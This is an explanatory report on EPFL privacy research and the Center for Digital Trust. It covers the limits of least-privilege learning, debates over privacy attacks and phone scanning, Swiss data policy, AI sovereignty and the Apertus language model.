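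Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, gave this idea its first precise definition. Let Y be the label the service is supposed to predict, Z the representation, and S any other attribute of the person or photo. In the simplest version,

utility = log₂ (chance of guessing Y from Z ÷ chance of guessing Y without Z)

leakage about S = log₂ (chance of guessing S from Z and Y ÷ chance of guessing S from Y alone)

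Leakage here means only what the representation reveals beyond the label, because the service has to learn the label anyway. But the label itself can reveal other attributes. In the face photos the team used, people labeled "attractive" were less often men, so a service that learns this label also learns something about the person's gender.

The theorem assumes that every label has a positive probability for every input. This suits subjective labels, where people could disagree about any photo. Under that assumption, if the utility is above a number γ, the leakage is also above γ for at least one attribute.

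Suppose the representation raises correct guesses of the label from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. Then no method of computing the representation can keep the gain for every other attribute below 1.6. The label is information about the photo, so the most that the representation reveals about the photo must be at least its utility. Knowing the label doesn't reduce this maximum, because an uncertain label never rules out any photo.

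An exception arises when the label is a fixed function of the input, such as whether a date of birth makes someone an adult. The phone can compute the label itself and send the service nothing else. Similarly, each phone in DP-3T calculated its own user's exposure.

The theorem guarantees that some attribute S leaks, but S can be an artificial attribute of no interest to anyone, so the proof does not establish that race or religion must leak. In the proof of a simpler version, which does not subtract what the label reveals, the worst-case attribute is essentially the identity of the exact input. If a user sends one of 1,000 equally likely photos, a blind guess at which one is right 0.1% of the time, and a rise to about 0.16% would be enough to satisfy the theorem in the example above.

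In local differential privacy, each person's device randomizes its own message, and no message may be more than 2^ε times as likely for one input as for another. Stadler and colleagues proved that this also limits leakage to ε, and that it has the same ceiling on utility as least privilege. Some researchers had hoped that least privilege would reduce accuracy less than differential privacy does.

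Local differential privacy and the least-privilege measure share a ceiling, but local differential privacy is stricter because it limits the worst case for each person, while the least-privilege measure averages over the population. Suppose a phone works out a yes-or-no answer and reports it truthfully 80% of the time. If both answers are equally common, the service's guesses go from 50% to 80% correct, and its guesses about any attribute improve by a factor of at most 1.6. The corresponding factor for local differential privacy is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

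The researchers used 13,143 face images and 12 attributes, including smiling, gender and pale skin. They trained a network to predict one attribute, then gave an adversary the network's representation and the label and had it predict another attribute. They ran each experiment five times. For every task, the adversary's gain on at least one other attribute was larger than the network's gain on its own task. For example, a network trained to recognize smiles helped the adversary guess whether the person was white.

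The researchers then trained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but in every case the adversary's gain on another attribute exceeded the utility, which the researchers called a "whack-a-mole" effect. They found similar leaks with hospital records and with model updates in collaborative learning. These results make the theorem more worrying because the leaked attributes were ordinary ones that people might want to keep private.

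### How well the attacks work in practice

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that most attacks on trained models work less well in practice than research suggests. Suppose Alice knows only a few facts about her neighbor Neil, such as his age and job, and wants to know whether a model's training data included him. A matching record might belong to someone else, unless the data cover the whole population, in which case she already knows Neil is included. She could still learn his income, but only if everyone who shares his known traits earns about the same.

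Domingo-Ferrer adds that membership inference works best on overfitted models, which have learned their training data too closely and do badly on new data. A review that Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote found no attack that was both reliable and computationally practical against an accurate model that was not overfitted. Testing every possible record usually takes too much computation, and an attacker who reconstructs an image often cannot check that it is real. Domingo-Ferrer considers differential privacy often unnecessary, since it can lower accuracy by ten points or more.

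The argument about Neil assumes that Alice knows little and wants certainty. In SPRING's game, the adversary has the whole record, and another patient is unlikely to have the same extreme values. An adversary also may not need certainty, since an insurer might act on an 85% chance.

But SPRING assumes a well-informed adversary who already has a patient's full hospital record. Such an adversary learns little from confirming that the record was in a dataset of hospital stays, unless membership itself is revealing, as at an HIV clinic. Stadler and colleagues also tested an adversary who lacked one value, the length of the stay. Against this adversary, the synthetic data protected all five unusual patients almost completely, while the older procedure gave three of them very little protection.

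The two sides disagree less about collaborative learning. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that participants who see each other's gradients may be able to reconstruct data, which is how SPRING's attack on decentralized learning worked. His critique also mostly doesn't address the least-privilege theorem, because the critique is about training data and the theorem also covers what people send to a finished model.

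SPRING's results support Domingo-Ferrer's optimism for most people in a large dataset, since randomly chosen records were nearly safe even without differential privacy. But a data holder with a duty to protect everyone cannot rely on records being safe on average.

### Scanning private messages on phones

SPRING's concern that others could reuse data or software for a new purpose also shaped Troncoso's position on scanning phones for illegal material. In August 2021 Apple proposed that iphones check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before backing them up to iCloud. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with a list based on images collected by child-protection organizations. Resizing a photo or making similar changes would not prevent a match. Matches could lead to human review and a report to the authorities.

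The case for scanning on the phone is that it would let companies find abuse images while messages stayed encrypted in transit. Companies already search unencrypted uploads on their servers, and in 2020 Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States. They cannot search end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Finding the images matters because their continued circulation harms the victims again. Apple also limited its search to images certified as illegal, and users could avoid it by turning off the backup.

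In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers, including Troncoso, rejected the idea. They argued that only policy would keep the list limited to abuse images. Users could not inspect the list, because the images behind it are illegal to possess. A government could order additions, or an attacker could alter an abuse image so that its fingerprint also matched a political photo. They noted that the European Union already wanted to include terrorism and organized crime. China's Green Dam software, which the government required on new PCs from 2009, was marketed as a pornography filter but also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them.

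The researchers applied the principles of least privilege and purpose limitation to phone scanning. A scanner on every phone could search any file after a software update, whereas a speed camera that records only speeding cars in one place is hard to use for anything else. The researchers also doubted that scanning would catch determined criminals, who could alter images or switch apps.

They do not object to all matching of data on phones. DP-3T phones also compared private data with a downloaded list, but each phone showed the result only to its owner.

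A list on a company's server is open to some of the same abuse. Scanning on the phone also gives access to files that people never share, but Apple's design did not scan stored photos outside the backup. The case against that design therefore depends heavily on a prediction that governments would demand more. Green Dam and the European plans make this plausible, though not certain. The benefits were also uncertain because, as Abelson and colleagues noted, nobody had published proper statistics on the outcomes of existing reports. Apple postponed the launch after researchers published attacks on its fingerprinting algorithm.

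Ana-Maria Cretu had worked on the same problem before she joined SPRING in November 2023. Her *News archive* lists a paper from earlier that year on scanning algorithms that hide facial recognition as a second purpose, and an October 2024 interview on the pitfalls of current scanning proposals.

### Work since the move to Bochum

SPRING's machine learning papers since Troncoso's move include work on recognizing children in images and on preventing image generators from producing abuse material. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) presents images and captions for testing tools that detect minors. The dataset includes fictional children and partly visible bodies, which earlier collections covered less well. The team used it to compare three detectors, including a commercial age-estimation system. Kireev and Troncoso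 listed both Bochum and EPFL as affiliations.

They also worked with Cretu, who has since moved to the German research center CISPA, and with partners at Georgetown University and the Swiss defense agency armasuisse. Their paper, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), reports that filtering training data offers limited protection when developers keep a model's parameters private and none when they publish them. CISPA lists the paper among its 2026 conference papers.

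## The Center for Digital Trust's work with industry and government, 2018 to 2026

Eight organizations had expressed strong interest in joining C4DT when EPFL (2017) announced it in December 2017. At the founding assembly on 2 November 2018, EPFL (2018) named 12 partners: the International Committee of the Red Cross, Lausanne University Hospital, the Lombard Odier Foundation, Swiss Post, the telephone company Swisscom, the reinsurer Swiss Re, the online bank Swissquote and five technology companies (ByzGen, Cisco, ELCA, Kudelski and SICPA).

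Partners contribute money and their experts' time. In return, they get courses, early access to EPFL research, and help setting up projects with labs. C4DT doesn't appear to publish its fees. Start-ups can join for two years, as the security company Brightside AI did.

The number of labs has grown much more than the number of partners. C4DT had 15 industry partners and 38 labs in October 2025, according to its *Showcase v2.0*, and 14 industry partners and 46 labs by August 2026, according to its *About us*. The 12 partners of 2018 included a hospital and the Red Cross, so that figure is not strictly comparable with the later counts of industry partners.

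Jean-Pierre Hubaux, whose group helped build SF-GWAS, has been the center's academic director from the start. Olivier Crochat, the executive director, already held that post at the founding assembly.

C4DT divides its work into five areas. The Academy designs courses for partners, and the Agency matches them with labs. In one such project, the defense agency armasuisse and an EPFL lab set out to study how slightly altered text can mislead translation models. The Embassy builds relations with authorities and with similar centers abroad, and in August 2024 C4DT hosted 16 such centers at Glion, above Montreux. The Factory turns lab software into something partners can try. The Policy area writes papers and organizes conferences for decision-makers. It was not among the four areas that C4DT presented in 2018.

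### From lab code to working software

The Factory's engineers take on a project from a lab, assess how far along it is and work out what it still needs before other people can use it. C4DT presents the results in a public showcase with 47 entries, including six each from Troncoso's lab, Jaggi's lab and Bryan Ford's Decentralized Distributed Systems Laboratory (DEDIS).

Each project's page grades its maturity and shows separately whether C4DT and the lab still support it. In October 2025, the page for the showcase software listed both kinds of support as active. By April 2024, C4DT had marked Calypso, a DEDIS system, as inactive and retired. Calypso stores encrypted data on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together, and those computers jointly control who may decrypt the data.

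C4DT routinely archives its demonstrators after two years and gives people a version to run on their own computers, according to C4DT's *Publications*. Some lab software has also been used in commercial products. ByzGen built a DEDIS service much like Calypso into Falkor, its platform for sharing sensitive data, and another company, Covata, connected Falkor to its own security software, according to C4DT's *Project archive*.

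EPFL itself also adopted an electronic voting system from Ford's lab, introducing it for internal elections in 2018. In 2024 the lab and the Factory finished a successor, D-Voting, which keeps the votes on a blockchain so that several organizations can oversee an election. These cases show that lab code can reach users, but they are weak evidence of demand elsewhere, because ByzGen was a C4DT partner and EPFL runs the center.

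The Factory also teaches. In 2023 a member of SPRING gave an introduction to computing on encrypted data, with federated learning as the example. In June 2024 staff from eight partners, including Swiss Post, the Red Cross and the federal government's IT office, attended a workshop on the risks of fine-tuning language models.

Some of this technical work concerned electronic identity (e-ID), a politically disputed subject in Switzerland. In 2021 Swiss voters rejected an e-ID law, largely because a private company would have controlled users' data, according to C4DT. The government then opened a trial version of a new system, which the Factory tested and described in a series of articles. C4DT also held a privacy workshop on the e-ID for 14 people from seven partners, according to its *News*. Voters narrowly approved the new e-ID in September 2025.

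### Advice to Swiss authorities

C4DT's first major policy paper, published in 2024, is about digital platforms that come between a public service and its users. Matthias Finger, an emeritus professor at EPFL, wrote it with Melanie Kolbe-Guyot, then C4DT's head of policy. If passengers buy train tickets through a private app, for example, the app's owner learns who travels where and takes a margin on each sale, while the state still pays for the tracks. Finger expects that the government would eventually have to pay more or let the service get worse. His prediction holds only if the platform doesn't bring in enough new passengers or savings to cover its margin, and he and Kolbe-Guyot accept that platforms can make some services more efficient.

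In EPFL's *Safeguarding the public service in the digital era*, Finger and Kolbe-Guyot recommend that Swiss authorities make platforms share user data with public service providers and negotiate a share of the profits to help finance the infrastructure. They also recommend transparent prices, continued physical access, a look at state-owned alternatives and a single federal unit responsible for digital policy.

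The same two authors wrote a 2025 paper on data policy for a project that C4DT started to support the Federal Chancellery, which had been coordinating work on a "Swiss data ecosystem" since 2023. The project's recommendations were addressed to the Federal Council (the Swiss government) and parliament. *Datenstrategie, -policy und -regulierung für die Schweiz* (Kolbe-Guyot, 2025) argues that data holders will share too little if the market is left to itself. Many people can use the same data without using them up, but whoever holds the data can keep others out. Economists call such things club goods, and railways are another example. The holder has least reason to share the most valuable data, so Kolbe-Guyot concludes that the state needs to intervene more strongly as data become more valuable.

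The paper has six recommendations:

- a national data strategy that covers business as well as government
- a balance between privacy and public benefit
- clear political leadership, with a central coordinating office
- a legal basis for exchanging and using data
- common standards and access to basic datasets
- an active Swiss part in setting international standards

Kolbe-Guyot also criticizes "digital self-determination", the idea that people should decide how others may use their data. The government had based its plans for data sharing on this idea and extended it to companies. Kolbe-Guyot warns that this extension could create a kind of bank secrecy for company data. Kolbe-Guyot would instead give people privacy rights and companies only protection for their investments. This distinction is sensible, but some company data are about customers or patients, and lawmakers would have to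 decide which rule applies to those.

Paola Daniore, who led the evaluation of SwissCovid from 2021 to 2022, wrote C4DT's 2025 report on reusing health data. Hospitals share little data because they see sharing as risky, so nobody can measure the benefits, which gives hospitals even less reason to share. EPFL's *Health data is an untapped resource* lists six recommendations for breaking this cycle: financial rewards and penalties, guidelines for assessing risk, fuller registries of existing datasets, rules that cover both the use and the protection of data, a common vision, and better communication of the benefits. In *Enabling Health Data-Sharing in Decentralized Systems*, Daniore addresses both federal and cantonal bodies because the cantons run much of Swiss health care.

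Reuse on this scale conflicts with purpose limitation. SPRING's results on synthetic data also suggest that a risk guideline would need to deal with unusual patients separately. Another C4DT paper from 2025 acknowledges the trade-off between privacy and usefulness and recommends that European policymakers start from the purpose of sharing data rather than from a technology.

Daniore first came to C4DT through its policy fellowship, which supports scholars and practitioners who write about technology and public policy. As a fellow, she co-wrote *Public Trust in a Swiss Health Data Space* (Daniore, Zavattaro and Gille, 2024), a study of health data. Another fellow, Leonila Guglya, examined whether international rules on developing and selling software serve the technology industry well.

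There is no clear evidence that Swiss authorities adopted a recommendation because C4DT made it. The closest match is a planned framework law on the reuse of data, which fits the data paper's call for a legal basis. The Federal Council included the law in its priorities for 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026* (2025). But parliament had already adopted a motion for a secure legal framework and shared data spaces by July 2023, according to Wüst's slides, *Swiss Data Ecosystem* (2023). The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Swiss Data Ecosystem Contact Point*, which coordinates data-sharing projects, was ordered in December 2023 and opened in January 2025. The Chancellery consulted EPFL and other organizations on its plans, so EPFL researchers may have had some influence before the paper came out.

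Another parliamentary motion led to a National Cyber Security Centre project on Switzerland's most important digital data. C4DT organized the first of the project's three workshops, took part in the other two and supplied a summary for the final report.

### Who pays for the advice

Companies with an interest in Swiss digital policy pay part of C4DT's costs. The center doesn't appear to have published rules on how far partners may influence its papers, and it shares slides from its general assemblies and advisory committee only with partners. Hubaux also has a business interest. According to GESDA's public biography, *Jean-Pierre Hubaux*, he co-founded Tune Insight, the company that worked with Jaggi on memorization. Tune Insight sells software for analyzing sensitive data across organizations, so it could gain if hospitals shared more data.

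The recommendation that platforms be required to share user data with public services could benefit Swiss Post, a C4DT partner. But the data paper opposes strong secrecy for company data, a position some partners would probably dislike. These examples don't show that a partner changed a conclusion, but they do mean that readers have to judge each paper by its arguments. A published policy on conflicts of interest would help them.

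### The turn to AI

C4DT's September 2023 conference was about cloud computing and how far Switzerland could control it. Its big autumn conferences in the next three years were all about AI. The conference on 1 October 2024, held with EPFL's AI Center and the Initiative for Media Innovation, was about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound. The organizers asked how deepfakes, and AI that helps spread them, might affect election results and trust in voting. The conference on 19 November 2025 was about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and the security and economic problems they might cause.

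The conference on 10 November 2026 was about how Switzerland could avoid depending on American and Chinese AI. The program, C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), defines sovereignty as the ability to control one's own data, infrastructure and models, along with the legal and economic conditions around them. C4DT based its case on two events from the first half of 2026: the United States restricted foreigners' access to its most advanced models, and some companies used up a year's AI budget within months even though the price per token had fallen. C4DT argued that countries without influence over AI would probably lose control of their economies. The US restrictions show that losing access is a real risk, but the prediction about whole economies goes well beyond what they show.

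The Swiss government shares some of the concern. It warns in a report, summarized by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that states are increasingly willing to use access to technology they control to exert pressure.

C4DT's *Recordings of AI Sovereignty Conference* (2026) has four sessions. The first compares what other middle powers are doing, and the program listed speakers on Britain, Singapore, Spain and Canada. The second covers Swiss research. Rachid Guerraoui's topic was running large open models on local machines without losing accuracy, and Robert West's was aligning models with Swiss values from the start of training. The October program called the third session "Industry and Civil Society Perspectives", but the recording's title mentions only Swiss industry. The speakers listed for that session included an executive from ELCA, one of C4DT's first partners. The fourth covers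 turning the government's existing implementation plan into a national strategy, with legal proposals from Yaniv Benhamou of the University of Geneva.

### Apertus

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a large language model, in September 2025. Jaggi leads the project with Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. In much of Jaggi's earlier research, data holders did not share their records, but the team trained Apertus on publicly available data, using one supercomputer, Alps. The team documents the training data, code and development process, and anyone may use and adapt the model under an open-source license.

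Using public data still raises privacy questions, because people may not want a model to learn from what they once put online. Website owners can tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away. The Apertus team applies these requests even to pages that were copied before the owner objected. An objection made after training does not change that version of the model. The team also tries to remove personal data from the training material at scale, according to Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*.

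To reduce memorization, the team trained the first version with Goldfish loss, which leaves a small share of the words in each passage out of the training signal. The model never learns to predict those words, so it tends to make mistakes when reproducing the passage. This works against word-for-word copying, but the model can still learn a fact about a person and express it in different words. Fine-tuning Apertus on an organization's own records may also bring memorization back, as Jaggi and colleagues found with other models.

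The three institutions released version 1.5 in 2026. On 17 September the Swiss company Proton announced that it would offer the model in its AI assistant, Lumo, where tens of millions of people can use it. Proton encrypts the conversations so that it cannot read them, but users can choose to send the Apertus team anonymized feedback on the answers. Schlag called such feedback the one ingredient that open models had lacked. The feedback will come only from volunteers who already use a privacy-focused service, so it may not represent the wider public.

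Critics say national models cost too much. C4DT itself recommended an article on whether governments are wasting billions on them. Its summary mentions Apertus and lists very high costs and the need for enormous computing power and scarce talent. The funding gap is large. By C4DT's figures, investors put $170.9 billion into generative AI in 2025, most of it in the United States and China. Apertus almost certainly lags well behind the best models from those countries. Eamonn Maguire, Proton's director of AI, supports the project but accepts part of the objection, saying that Europe's AI must be competitive or people won't use it.

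Sovereignty could mean that a country must train its own model, or only that it must be able to run one. A hospital that downloads an open Chinese or American model can keep using it on its own machines after an export ban. EPFL runs an AI platform for its staff and researchers entirely on campus infrastructure, which is much cheaper than training a model and keeps users' data on campus. But the hospital would depend on the foreign developer for new versions, and usually could not check what data the model was trained on.

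The case for Apertus is stronger on transparency than on independence in general, since Alps relies on chips from the American company Nvidia. Researchers can inspect the model's training data, and public bodies can check how it treats opt-outs. Whether this transparency is worth the cost depends on how many users need it. Lumo offers Apertus alongside other models, so the share of users who choose it would be useful evidence.
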